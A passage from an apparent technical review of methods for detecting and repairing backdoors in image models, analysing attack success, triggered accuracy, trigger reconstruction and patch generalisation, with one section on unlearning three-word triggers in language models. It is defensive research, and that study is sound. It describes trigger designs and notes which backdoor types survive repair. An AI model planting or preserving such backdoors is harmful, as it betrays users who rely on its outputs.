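A direct measurement is better. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), a paper on backdoors that are hard to detect, computes the attack success rate of a backdoored model and a corresponding clean model on the same triggered test inputs. The clean model has no backdoor, so the share of inputs it places in the target class is the floor for attack success. If the tester also records how many inputs the clean model labels correctly, the same run gives a ceiling for triggered accuracy.

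Triggered accuracy needs such a ceiling because a trigger can hide the object. In one test, Liu and colleagues used a trigger made of two squares in opposite corners, each 10 pixels wide. After the patch, attack success was 3.78%, but triggered accuracy was only 67.58%, about nine points below the clean accuracy of 76.49%. With the single white square, the gap was three points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger trigger may cover important parts of the picture. Two such squares take up about a fifth of a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR10 image. A clean model would also fail on some of these pictures, and testing one would show how much of the gap the patch causes.

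Even when the trigger hides nothing, the usual comparison is slightly unfair, because clean accuracy covers all the test images while triggered accuracy leaves out the target class. The patched STL10 classifier has an overall clean accuracy of 76.59%. If it gets 90% of clean target-class images right, its accuracy on the other nine classes must be 75.1%, and the true shortfall of triggered accuracy is 1.7 points. If it gets only 60% of the target class right, its accuracy on the others is 78.4% and the shortfall is 5 points. Comparing the same non-target images with and without the trigger avoids this problem and takes almost no extra work, because the tester already has both versions.

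Liu and colleagues describe triggered accuracy as close to clean accuracy in all their settings. This is a fair description of the STL10 classifier built on CLIP, where triggered accuracy was 95.06% and clean accuracy was 95.65%, but it is generous for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On SVHN, triggered accuracy was 65.39% against a clean accuracy of 78.49% with one extractor, and 61.04% against 76.21% with another. Attack success in these two cases was 5.97% and 7.94%, so most of the lost correct answers were replaced by wrong digits other than the target. Part of the loss may come from the square covering a digit. Attack success rates alone would not reveal these drops of 13 and 15 points.

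### Does recovery get harder with more classes?

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 12 attacks against 16 defences on four image datasets and plotted triggered accuracy against attack success for each pair. A point's distance from the line where the two rates add up to 100% reflects the other-class error. Overall, the distances grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR10 through GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR100 to Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues conclude that recovering the true label is harder when there are more labels.

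The explanation is plausible, but the datasets differ in other ways, as their figures for normally trained models make clear. The last column gives the triggered accuracy to expect from a repair that recovers nothing, if the classes are equal in size:

| Dataset | Classes | Error of a normally trained model (%) | 1/(K − 1) (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 6.35 | 11.1 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 1.89 | 2.4 |
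| CIFAR100 | 100 | 29.03 | 1.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 42.19 | 0.5 |

Even a complete repair on Tiny ImageNet would leave an other-class error of around 42%, because an unattacked model makes that many mistakes. Ordinary errors alone could therefore explain why Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR100 rank high. They cannot explain the whole ranking, because the defences left a larger gap on GTSRB than on CIFAR10, even though the unattacked GTSRB model makes fewer mistakes.

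*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), a survey with 122,236 experiments of its own, adjusts for task difficulty with a measure called the recovery difference ratio. This is clean accuracy before the repair minus triggered accuracy after it, divided by clean accuracy before the repair. The ratio is zero when the repaired model classifies triggered images as accurately as the original model classified clean ones. For most of the defences examined closely, the median ratio still rose from CIFAR10 to GTSRB and again to Tiny ImageNet, with CLP and SAU the exceptions.

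Chance explains some of the rise, but about ten points at most. A repair that sends every triggered image to one wrong class gets 11% of them right by luck on CIFAR10 and almost none on Tiny ImageNet. The datasets also differ in training images per class, with 5,000 for CIFAR10, about 900 for GTSRB and 500 for the other two. Merging the classes into fewer groups while keeping the same images would isolate the effect of class count.

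In *Mudjacking*, the full method brought triggered accuracy to 57.64% on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, against a clean accuracy of 61.76%, a relative shortfall of 7%. The extractor had been backdoored through poisoned data. For the house numbers, with only ten classes, the relative shortfall was 17% and 20%. The attacks and extractors differed, so this does not refute Wu and colleagues, but the number of classes is clearly not the only thing that matters.

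### Which papers measure recovery

Dunnett and colleagues surveyed 18 repair methods and found that only the inventors of SAU had measured whether triggered images get their true labels back. Abad and colleagues list three common measures of task performance in the defence literature: clean accuracy, attack success and certified accuracy (the accuracy that a method can guarantee). Their list does not include triggered accuracy.

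Some recent work does report it. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) proposes IMS, which removes the parts of a network that the backdoor relies on, and compares it with other repairs in 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and share of poisoned data. This table gives the medians for IMS and three methods that rely on fine-tuning, when the defender has either 2 or 100 clean images per class. The shortfall is the recovery difference ratio from the survey.

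| Method | Attack success, 2 images (%) | Shortfall, 2 images (%) | Attack success, 100 images (%) | Shortfall, 100 images (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAU | 1.9 | 57.7 | 2.3 | 37.1 |
| BTI-DBF | 4.6 | 56.4 | 1.9 | 24.4 |
| FT-SAM | 4.6 | 55.3 | 3.3 | 15.5 |
| IMS | 5.6 | 38.9 | 4.2 | 21.2 |

With two images per class, ranking the methods by lowest attack success almost reverses their ranking by recovery. SAU has the lowest attack success rate and the largest shortfall, while IMS has the highest attack success rate and the smallest shortfall. With 100 images, FT-SAM's attack success rate is one percentage point higher than SAU's, but its shortfall is less than half as large. The medians come from separate distributions, so a single model may not have both figures in a row. With two images per class, part of the shortfall also comes from general damage, since these methods cut clean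 accuracy by between 17% and 26%. General damage does not explain SAU's shortfall of 37.1% with 100 images, where its median loss of clean accuracy was 4.5%.

SAU's training objective is a possible reason. The method alters clean images slightly until the original model and the model being repaired make the same mistake, then trains the model being repaired to give that wrong label a lower probability. In the 2024 survey's version of the loss, the term for the altered images penalises the wrong label but doesn't reward the true one. The graph defence on Cora worked in much the same way. Several methods in the survey do teach the true label for inputs with imitation triggers, but Dunnett and colleagues saw no substantial improvement in recovery from the methods that try to model the trigger.

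Other recent papers still leave recovery out of their main measures. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) uses clean accuracy, attack success and a score that combines the two. It reports near-zero attack success with high clean accuracy. Fine-tuning with the training set achieved the same on STL10, but the fine-tuned model misclassified almost nine in ten triggered images.

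The usual figures put an upper limit on recovery, but they don't show how low triggered accuracy might be. Triggered accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus the attack success rate. *SAGE* reports 46.2% attack success for its method against one clean-label attack, so at most 53.8% of those triggered images can have the right label. Clean accuracy sets a second, approximate limit, because a trigger seldom makes a picture easier to recognise. FLARE, a rival defence in the same paper, had the lowest attack success rate on three of the four attacks, but its clean accuracy was between 46% and 55%, so about half of the triggered images would be wrong even if the trigger had no effect.

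Outside the laboratory, a defender often cannot measure attack success or triggered accuracy because it has no triggered inputs. The client who caught one can estimate both by pasting the reconstructed trigger onto its own labelled images and counting the labels the model gives them, although the results depend on how accurate the reconstruction is.

### When a wrong answer is still a gain

An attacker usually wants one particular mistake. In the *BadNets* example, the attacker wants a car to read a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. If the patched model reads it as a give-way sign instead, it is still wrong, but the car will at least slow down. Liu, Huang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a fraud detector to pass certain transactions as normal. If the detector assigns such a transaction to the wrong kind of fraud, it has still flagged it, so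 the attacker gains nothing.

The gain depends on what the other labels lead to and whether the attacker can exploit them. If the patch has moved all triggered inputs to one new class, the attacker needs only one trial to find out which. Even if that class happens to be useless to the attacker, the trigger still controls the model's answer. If the wrong labels are scattered, the attacker can no longer choose the outcome but can still cause a failure by putting a sticker on a sign. A yellow note put there innocently would cause the same failure. Dunnett and colleagues similarly argue that low recovery matters in deployment even when the errors do not serve the attacker's original purpose.

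On STL10, fine-tuning with the training set produces 4.78 fewer target-class errors per 100 triggered images than BEAGLE using the reconstructed trigger, but 47.97 more errors of other kinds. It is the better choice only if a target-class error does more than ten times as much harm as another error. Compared with the full method, it produces 1.95 fewer target-class errors and 64.19 more of the others, so the ratio would have to be about 33. The difference in harm may be that large in some security applications, such as a face-recognition lock where the target class is the one person allowed in. For a general photo classifier, fine-tuning leaves nearly all of the harm in place.

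## How far the repair reaches: other images, positions and triggers

Most of the triggered accuracies for photographs in the previous section come from one kind of test. The tester takes new pictures and puts the old trigger in its old place. A real attacker could move the white square to another corner, or switch to a second trigger that the client has never met. "Unseen" can therefore mean at least four things:

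- a new image with the reported trigger in its usual place;
- the reported trigger in a new position;
- a second trigger that the same attacker built into the model;
- a trigger of a different kind, for example a faint change to the whole image when the reported trigger was a patch of pixels.

Liu and colleagues define generalisability only over new images with the same trigger. In their definition, t is the trigger in the reported picture, and they describe a trigger by both its pattern and its location, so a white square in another corner is, strictly, another trigger. The usual attack success rate also covers only new images with the same trigger.

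A paper can test many triggers without testing whether a patch against one trigger also stops another. Liu and colleagues tried six: a white square, a square and a triangle of random pixels, an apple logo, an emoji, and a pair of squares in opposite corners. After the patch, attack success was between 2.39% and 3.78%, and triggered accuracy between 67.58% and 73.69%. But they put each trigger into a separate model and then reported a picture with that same trigger, so all six results measure how well the patch works on new images with the same trigger. They did not test whether a patch made against the white square would also stop the emoji.

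### Finding the trigger in one picture

A patch can only learn to ignore what the provider pastes onto clean images, so its reach depends on how well the provider estimates the trigger. Liu and colleagues estimate the trigger in three steps from the client's pair of images, the truck with the square (x_b) and the truck without it (x_r).

1. They measure the mismatch between the two feature vectors as 1 − sim(h(x_b), h(x_r)).
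2. They score every pixel of x_b by its influence on this mismatch. Their default method, occlusion, covers one small region at a time and records how the mismatch changes. Covering a wheel should make little difference, while covering the square should bring the vector back towards those of other trucks.
3. They split the scores into two clusters and keep the one with the higher average. Those pixels, in their original colours and places, are the reconstructed trigger, t_b.

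The procedure for text is the same, with words in place of pixels. Other methods score pixels by their effect on the predicted label, which the provider cannot compute.

The reconstructed trigger then goes into the loss term for generalisability,

L_g = −average of sim(h′(x ⊕ t_b), h′(x)),

where the average runs over the clean images and x_r. The loss is lowest when pasting t_b onto a picture leaves the direction of its vector unchanged.

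In one test, the patch worked almost as well with an artificial reference image as with a real one. The client sent only the vector h(x_r), and the provider started from a random image and adjusted it until its vector was similar to h(x_r). Attack success after the patch was 2.60% with this artificial image, compared with 2.39% with a real photo of a truck.

The scoring method matters more. Liu and colleagues compared four:

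| Scoring method | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Triggered accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 76.59 | 2.39 | 73.38 |
| Grad-CAM | 76.47 | 3.42 | 71.44 |
| Saliency map | 76.58 | 11.88 | 61.72 |
| Guided backpropagation | 76.29 | 13.56 | 61.67 |

The reconstructions from occlusion and Grad-CAM contained most of the white square, while the other two contained only part of it. A patch trained on part of the square leaves some of the backdoor working. Other-class error is between 24% and 26% in every row, so when a poor reconstruction reduces the number of correct answers, nearly all of those lost revert to the attacker's class.

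The provider would not detect this by measuring only effectiveness and locality, because all four patches corrected the reported picture and their clean accuracies differ by only 0.3 points.

### Estimating the trigger from the model or from several inputs

In *Neural Cleanse*, from 2019, Wang and colleagues needed no triggered input at all. Their method takes a classifier and some clean images, and asks of each label in turn what is the smallest change that would send every image to it. They write a triggered image as

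x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ,

where Δ is a pattern of colours and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. For each label, an optimiser looks for the m and Δ that minimise the classification loss for that label plus a penalty on the size of the mask. It adjusts the penalty so that over 99% of the clean images still go to the label. A backdoor is a shortcut to its target class, so the mask for that class should be unusually small. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its mask is an outlier on the small side, and treat the mask and pattern as the reconstructed trigger.

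To patch the model, they pasted this trigger onto a fifth of the images in a small training sample, kept the correct labels, and trained for one pass over the sample. They compared this with training on the attacker's real trigger and on clean images only. The first four models in the table learned the backdoor from poisoned data. The last two were attacked with a trigger designed to activate chosen neurons.

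| Model | Attack success before (%) | Reconstructed trigger (%) | Real trigger (%) | Clean images only (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 99.90 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 93.37 |
| Traffic signs | 97.40 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 95.69 |
| YouTube Face | 97.20 | 6.70 | 0.00 | 95.10 |
| PubFig (faces) | 97.03 | 6.09 | 1.41 | 93.30 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 99.90 | 3.70 | 0.00 | 10.91 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 97.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

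The first four rows are good evidence for the reconstructions, because clean images alone barely weakened those backdoors. The last two rows are weaker evidence, because training on clean images accounted for most or all of the drop in attack success. Knowing the real trigger helped most on YouTube Face and PubFig, where the reconstruction left more than 6% of attacks working. The figures are all attack success rates measured with the real trigger on new images, and Wang and colleagues did not report triggered accuracy.

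A reconstructed trigger can activate the backdoor without resembling the original. For Trojan Square, the reconstructed mask was about an eleventh the size of the real one and sat elsewhere in the picture, yet it caused misclassification at least as reliably. Wang and colleagues also tried a different patch, which switches off the neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. After they removed 30% of the neurons in one layer, the reconstructed trigger succeeded on 10.1% of images, but the real one succeeded on 87.3%. A defender who could test only with the reconstruction would have thought the patch nearly complete. Reconstructed triggers therefore give the least reliable estimates of attack success when they also guided the repair.

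Later results mostly support using a good estimate in place of the real trigger. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructs triggers for CLIP models adapted to a particular task. Fine-tuning on these triggers cut the success rate of the BadCLIP attack from 98.48% to 7.61%, and clean accuracy stayed within about a percentage point. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that repair worked better for attacks whose triggers it had reconstructed more closely. A reconstructed trigger's size alone is a poor guide to its quality, though. On YouTube Face, the reconstructed mask was 91% as large as the original, but repair with it still left 6.70% of attacks working.

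*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) starts from more evidence: ten triggered images, a hundred clean ones, and a generative model that can produce realistic pictures. The method makes a rough guess at the trigger and removes it from a triggered image. The generative model turns the remainder into a plausible clean picture. Subtracting that picture from the triggered image gives a better estimate of the trigger, and the cycle repeats. To guide the process, the method requires the estimated trigger to send other clean images to the target class and the classifier to give the cleaned picture its true label.

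The method handles patch triggers with a mask, much as *Neural Cleanse* does. For triggers that alter the whole image, such as a colour filter or a slight warp, it models each new pixel as a weighted sum of the old pixel and its eight neighbours. Cheng and colleagues tested both kinds of trigger in ten attacks on CIFAR10 classifiers. Fine-tuning with the estimated triggers reduced average attack success from 99.3% to 4.8%, compared with 28.4% after fine-tuning on clean data. Some results were weaker than the average, including 13.6% for an attack that imitates a reflection in glass. Average clean accuracy fell from 91.4% to 88.1%.

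Neither method directly fits the provider's situation, because both work on a classifier with known labels. Liu and colleagues also have only one picture, so they can't compare examples to separate what belongs to the trigger from what belongs to the truck.

### Four harder backdoors

Liu and colleagues tested their method on four backdoors that each break one of its assumptions, again with the CIFAR10 extractor and the STL10 classifier.

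| Backdoor | Stage | Attack success rate (%) | Triggered accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square in a random position | before | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| | after standard patch | 41.43 | 28.42 |
| | after patch with varied positions | 3.50 | 65.26 |
| Two triggers, random positions | before | 97.31 | 0.21 |
| | after report of the blue trigger | 38.42 | 35.23 |
| | after report of the red trigger | 2.32 | 70.48 |
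| One source class | before | 64.38 (source), 37.33 (others) | 10.78 |
| | after | 3.79 (source), 3.22 (others) | 70.94 |
| Faint change to the whole image | before | 83.14 | 4.10 |
| | after patch with reconstructed trigger | 59.82 | 18.43 |
| | after patch with exact trigger | 7.35 | 71.71 |

Every patch in the table corrected the reported picture, and none lowered clean accuracy by more than 1.3 points. A provider who checked only effectiveness and locality would have accepted them all, including the one that left nearly 60% of attacks working.

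### When the trigger moves

The standard patch pastes the reconstructed square where it appeared in the client's image. If the attacker trained the backdoor to respond to the square anywhere, the patch covers only one of many possible positions. Attack success against such a backdoor still fell from 100% to 41.43%, so the extractor learned something about the square itself as well as its position in the corner. This is plausible for a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image.

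The remedy is to paste the square in a random place on each clean image during patching. This lowered attack success to 3.50%, but accuracy on triggered images recovered only to 65.26%, about 11 points below clean accuracy. Part of that gap may be because a square in the middle of an image hides more of the object than one in the corner.

When the trigger was a square that never moved, varying its position in the repair gave 3.19% attack success and 71.92% triggered accuracy, only slightly worse than the standard patch. A provider with one report cannot tell whether the trigger moves, so varying the position looks like the better default for a patch-shaped trigger.

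Testing a patch with a moved trigger can mislead, because the backdoor may never have responded to the trigger in its new position. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues trained classifiers with a trigger in one position and tested them with it in another, before any repair. On CIFAR10, a backdoor trained with the trigger in the top left corner also responded to it in the top right, but not in either bottom corner. This pattern did not appear on CIFAR100. Moved triggers worked better when the attacker had poisoned more of the training data.

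The same comparison for trigger strength used one attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image and another that adds a wave pattern. If the training trigger was above some minimum strength, the backdoor usually responded to a stronger version of it. The backdoor was less likely to respond to a weaker version.

These are measurements of backdoored models, so they don't directly show how far a patch reaches, but they suggest that the attack success rate in a new position means little on its own. If the trigger never worked in the bottom left corner, a rate of 2% there after the patch isn't evidence that the patch worked. The tester has to measure the rate in each position both before and after the patch.

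### A second trigger, and a second report

Liu and colleagues tested a model with two triggers, a blue square and a red one, and the attacker chose between them at random for each picture. The client first reported a picture with the blue square. The resulting patch, which varied the trigger's position, left attack success at 38.42% across both colours.

They do not give separate figures for red and blue, but the averages limit what those figures could be. If each colour appears on half of the test pictures, neither trigger could have succeeded on more than 76.8% of its pictures after the patch, because the average would then be higher than the measured one even if the other trigger never succeeded. By the same reasoning, each succeeded on at least 94.6% before the patch. The blue report therefore weakened the red trigger too, by at least about 18 points.

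The patch probably did little to restore correct answers on red pictures. Suppose it worked as well on blue pictures as on pictures with a single moving square, leaving about 3.5% attack success and 65% triggered accuracy. To match the measured averages, the red trigger must then still have succeeded on about 73% of red pictures, and the model can have classified only about 5% of them correctly. It would have assigned the remaining fifth or so to other wrong classes.

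A report of the red square completed the repair, bringing attack success to 2.32% and triggered accuracy to 70.48%. Liu and colleagues conclude that an attack with n different triggers needs n reports, one for each. Wang and colleagues needed fewer rounds of patching than there were triggers when the triggers differed only in position. They backdoored a traffic-sign classifier with nine white squares, at the corners, the edges and the centre, all with the same target class. One round of their method found and patched only one of the nine, but three rounds brought attack success below 5% for all of them. Each round reconstructs one trigger for the target class, so some patches must have also worked against squares that the method had not reconstructed. A patch may carry over more easily between positions than between colours, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish that.

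Further reports of a trigger that the provider has already patched add much less. In another test Liu and colleagues patched the same extractor three times, with a new report each time:

| Reports so far | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Triggered accuracy (%) | Other-class error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 76.46 | 99.82 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 76.51 | 3.43 | 71.43 | 25.14 |
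| 2 | 75.31 | 2.25 | 71.93 | 25.82 |
| 3 | 74.88 | 2.00 | 71.10 | 26.90 |

Repeated patching lowers attack success and brings the reconstructed trigger closer to the real one, which the paper takes as evidence of better generalisability. Triggered accuracy doesn't support this, because it is slightly lower after three reports than after one, and the pictures that left the target class seem to have gone to other wrong classes. The 1.43-point fall in attack success is also not much larger than the difference between the first patch here (3.43%) and the single patch in the paper's main comparison (2.39%).

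### Triggers that work on only some pictures

A source-specific backdoor is meant to act only when the trigger appears on images from one class. It might make the model label trucks as aeroplanes but not affect cats or ships. An overall attack success rate can hide such a backdoor. With ten classes of equal size, a trigger that always works on one source class and never on the other eight non-target classes has an overall success rate of 11%. The tester should therefore report attack success separately for each true class.

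The patch did well here, with attack success below 4% for both the source class and the others. This is the result one would hope for, because the loss term trains the extractor to ignore the square on every clean image, including trucks. But the backdoor was not very specific. Before the patch, it also worked on 37.33% of pictures from other classes, and only 10.78% of triggered pictures were classified correctly, so roughly half must have been assigned to wrong classes other than the target. If the backdoor had worked only on trucks, the extractor could have learned about the trigger only from clean images of trucks, and the patch might have learned more slowly.

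Source-specific triggers are harder for *Neural Cleanse* to find because it looks for one change that works on all images. Wang and colleagues suggest searching every pair of source and target classes instead. They report success with one pair on handwritten digits, but searching every pair multiplies the running time by the number of classes.

### A trigger spread over the whole image

The trigger for the last backdoor in the table is a change to the whole image that is too faint to notice. Liu and colleagues patched the extractor once with the trigger they had reconstructed from the client's picture and once with the attacker's exact trigger. The two patches differed only in the trigger used in L_g. Using the exact trigger instead of the reconstruction lowered attack success from 59.82% to 7.35% and raised triggered accuracy from 18.43% to 71.71%.

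Patching could have failed because the patching step can't make an extractor ignore a whole-image trigger, or because the trigger estimate was too poor. The same step works well with the exact trigger, so the poor estimate explains most of the failure, but not all of it, since 7.35% is still about three times the rate for the white square.

The estimate is poor because the method divides the pixels of x_b into those that belong to the trigger and those that don't, but here every pixel contains a little of the trigger and a lot of the truck. Even with better pixel scoring, the method would paste pieces of the truck onto the clean images and leave out the part of the trigger pattern in the pixels it didn't select.

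*BEAGLE* suggests that the problem can be solved, at least for classifiers. Its estimates reduced attack success to 2.7% for one invisible whole-image trigger and 1.5% for a slight warp. However, it had ten triggered images to compare. Liu and colleagues leave whole-image triggers in feature extractors to future work.

### Backdoors that nobody has reported

Detection experiments suggest that removing one backdoor may not disable others that work differently. Cheng and colleagues used their reconstructed triggers to build scanners, programs that search other models for similar backdoors, and tested them on 20 clean models and 20 with a warping trigger. A scanner built from examples of that trigger classified 93% of the models correctly. One built from patch triggers managed 50%, no better than chance, and one built from colour filters 53%. Detecting a backdoor is a different task from removing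 it, but a patch that relies on a reconstructed trigger also needs the right kind of reconstruction.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found more transfer in language models. They tested eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Two switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed its letter case, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time and measured the attack success of the others. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. A control run on ordinary text without triggers left the backdoors working, so forgetting does not explain the effect.

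The transfer was uneven. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost intact, and the fixed-sentence backdoors largely survived the removal of any other type. Bouger and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on whether two removals change the model's internal activity in similar ways. All their triggers were three words in a row, although the resulting behaviours differed. The experiment therefore tests transfer to another trigger of the same kind more than transfer to a different kind of trigger.

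A low attack success rate may not mean that the backdoor is gone, even for the trigger that the provider has patched. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) report traces of backdoors in repaired models with low attack success rates.

Bouger and colleagues propose using the transfer they found as a defence. A developer could plant harmless backdoors in a model and later remove them, hoping to disable any that an attacker had added. The developer would not know the attacker's trigger, so could not use it to check the result. An attacker who knew of the practice could also choose a fixed sentence as the trigger, the type that survived best in the researchers' tests.

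## How the three goals pull against each other

On STL10, plain fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning each lowered clean accuracy by several points, while the full method of Liu and colleagues did not lower it, so the loss was avoidable in that case. It is less clear whether better methods always avoid such losses, or whether the goals still conflict to some degree even with the best method.

### One loss for three goals

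Liu and colleagues add a locality term to the effectiveness and generalisability terms already described. Let D be the provider's set of clean inputs and |D| the number of inputs in it. As before, h is the original extractor, h′ the patched one, t_b the reconstructed trigger and sim the cosine similarity. The terms are:

- Effectiveness: L_e = −sim(h′(x_b), h′(x_r))
- Locality: L_l = −(1/(|D| + 1)) · Σ sim(h(x), h′(x))
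- Generalisability: L_g = −(1/(|D| + 1)) · Σ sim(h′(x ⊕ t_b), h′(x))

Both sums run over the inputs in D and the reference input x_r, which is why the divisor is |D| + 1. The provider looks for the parameters of h′ that minimise

L = L_e + λ_l·L_l + λ_g·L_g.

The weights λ_l and λ_g determine how much locality and generalisability count relative to effectiveness, which has a fixed weight of 1. Both λ_l and λ_g default to 1.

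Each term lies between −1 and 1, so none can grow large enough to outweigh the others. BAERASER, an earlier repair method, has no such limit. It subtracts the loss on images with imitation triggers from the loss on clean images, so training can lower the difference indefinitely by making the attacker's label less and less probable. Dunnett and colleagues warn in their 2024 survey that the subtracted loss can dominate after a few iterations.

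The training loop is ordinary gradient descent. With the settings of the main image tests, it runs as follows:

1. Start with h′ as an exact copy of h.
2. Draw a batch of 256 images from the 50,000 clean ones and x_r.
3. Paste the reconstructed trigger onto a copy of each image, and compute L from the batch and the client's pair.
4. Compute the gradient ∇L, the direction in which L rises fastest, and take a small step the other way: h′ ← h′ − α∇L, with a learning rate α of 0.001.
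5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 196 batches, which makes one epoch, and run 200 epochs.

This adds up to 39,200 updates. L_e doesn't depend on the batch, so the client's pair contributes to every update, and a single truck with its reference counts as much as the average over a whole batch. The locality term L_l doesn't affect the first update, because h′ still equals h, so L_l is at its minimum of −1 and its gradient is zero. It starts to affect the updates once the other two terms have changed the parameters.

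### Where the terms can conflict

All three terms act on the same parameters, so a step that lowers one may raise another. Some conflict is also built into the definitions. Let x_0 be the reported truck before the attacker added the square, so that x_b = x_0 ⊕ t. If the patch is perfectly local, h′(x_0) = h(x_0). If it also generalises perfectly, h′(x_b) = h′(x_0), so h′(x_b) = h(x_0). But perfect effectiveness means h′(x_b) = h′(x_r), which under perfect locality equals h(x_r). The patch can therefore meet all three goals perfectly only if h(x_0) = h(x_r), and the original extractor will rarely give two different photographs exactly the same vector.

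This conflict should usually be small, because the vector of x_b only has to fall in the region that the client's classifier labels as truck, and doesn't have to be identical to the reference's vector. The conflict would be larger if the reported truck looked very unlike the reference.

Locality and generalisability can also conflict on an ordinary photograph that happens to have a white corner. The backdoored extractor may already treat the corner as the trigger and produce a distorted vector, which the patch should keep for locality but correct for generalisability. This conflict should be rare when the trigger is a white square and more common when it resembles an everyday object.

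The limited supply of clean data is also a problem. L_l and L_g are averages over the images the provider has, so if D contains no pictures of house numbers, nothing in the loss directly preserves their vectors or trains the extractor to ignore the square when it appears on them.

### Leaving out one term

Liu and colleagues removed each term in turn and measured the result on STL10. Plain fine-tuning uses L_e alone with the same training settings, so it belongs in the same table:

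| Terms in the loss | x_b correct | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Triggered accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No patch | no | 76.46 | 99.82 | 0.10 |
| L_e | yes | 69.61 | 40.57 | 32.50 |
| L_e and L_l | yes | 76.70 | 26.49 | 50.57 |
| L_e and L_g | yes | 48.50 | 7.10 | 45.61 |
| L_l and L_g | no | 76.70 | 2.65 | 72.97 |
| All three | yes | 76.59 | 2.39 | 73.38 |

Removing locality did the most damage. Clean accuracy fell to 48.50%, 28 points below the full method. The training seems to have moved the extractor part of the way towards the useless one that returns the same vector for every image. The trigger had little effect on this extractor, with triggered accuracy only 2.9 points below clean accuracy, a slightly smaller gap than with the full method. Most of the 7.10% attack success is probably ordinary error, which would account for about 5.7% if it were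 spread evenly over the classes. The patch thus came close to generalisability as Liu and colleagues define it, with similar vectors for an image with and without the trigger. The patched model still misclassified more than half of the triggered images, because correct answers on them also depend on locality.

Without the generalisability term, attack success rose to 26.49%, still well below the 40.57% that remained after fine-tuning with L_e alone. Adding the locality term to plain fine-tuning therefore weakened the backdoor, and it also raised clean accuracy by seven points and triggered accuracy by 18 points. Effectiveness and locality support each other in this case, probably because many of the ways to bring x_b and x_r together also distort the vectors of clean images. L_l rules those out, so a larger share of the remaining solutions reduce the extractor's response to the square.

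Without the effectiveness term, the classifier still got the reported picture, x_b, wrong, although attack success fell to 2.65%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the term matters for correcting x_b. The evidence is weak, because the patched classifier got 27% of all triggered images wrong and x_b could have been among them by chance. But including the term has almost no downside, and a provider that has promised to fix a particular picture has good reason to do so.

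The two patches with 76.70% clean accuracy are 0.11 points ahead of the full method, or about nine of the 8,000 test images. That gap is too small to count as a loss of accuracy, because clean accuracy ranged from 76.56% to 77.44% when Liu and colleagues kept the patched extractor and changed only the settings for training the client's classifier.

### Changing the weights and the clean data

Changing the weights tests for conflict more directly than removing a term does. If one extractor minimised all three terms at once, it would minimise every positively weighted sum of them, so the choice of weights would not matter. If the goals conflicted strongly, each choice of weights would produce a different compromise.

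Liu and colleagues found very little conflict between the goals. The patch met all three as long as neither weight (λ_l or λ_g) was zero. Triggered accuracy fell slightly when λ_l was 3 or more, and clean accuracy fell slightly when λ_g was 3 or more. Both effects are expected, since a larger weight on one term leaves the others a smaller share of the total. Training for 200 epochs instead of 50 had a similarly small effect, raising triggered accuracy from 71.29% to 73.38% and lowering clean accuracy from 76.89% to 76.59%.

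Other models lost somewhat more clean accuracy. The largest loss in the main results was 2.5 points, from 48.44% to 45.92%, for an extractor trained on image-text pairs and tested on 100 ImageNet classes.

The amount of clean data the patch needs depends on the task the client uses the extractor for. For the STL10 photographs, all the measures levelled off once the provider had more than 5,000 images, a tenth of the CIFAR10 pre-training set. For house numbers, attack success levelled off at 500 images, but triggered accuracy kept rising with more images. A provider that measured only attack success would have stopped collecting data too early. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ because STL10 resembles CIFAR10 more closely than the house numbers do.

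The source of the clean images mattered less:

| Source of clean images | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Triggered accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR10 | 76.59 | 2.39 | 73.38 |
| STL10 | 76.60 | 2.71 | 72.82 |
| ImageNet | 75.88 | 2.44 | 72.24 |

A provider that no longer has the original training data can evidently use other photographs with a loss of about a point. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of the images in all three collections. A narrow collection, such as one of faces, would be a harder test.

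### Intact backdoors and ruined models

The conflict looks much worse in the experiments that Abad and colleagues published in November 2025. They ran more than 3,000 tests on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They combined four network architectures with five attacks and poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data.

Of the 13 defences in the main comparison, only three change a trained model and so count as patches here. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal activity. I-BAU searches for a single change to the inputs that causes as many errors as possible, and trains the model to resist it. The third, AIBD, works on both inputs and parameters, and Abad and colleagues class it as a post-training defence. Of the other ten, six act during training and two clean the data before training. The last two, BadExpert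 and Scale-Up, screen the inputs to a finished model for triggers, so they leave the backdoor in the parameters by design.
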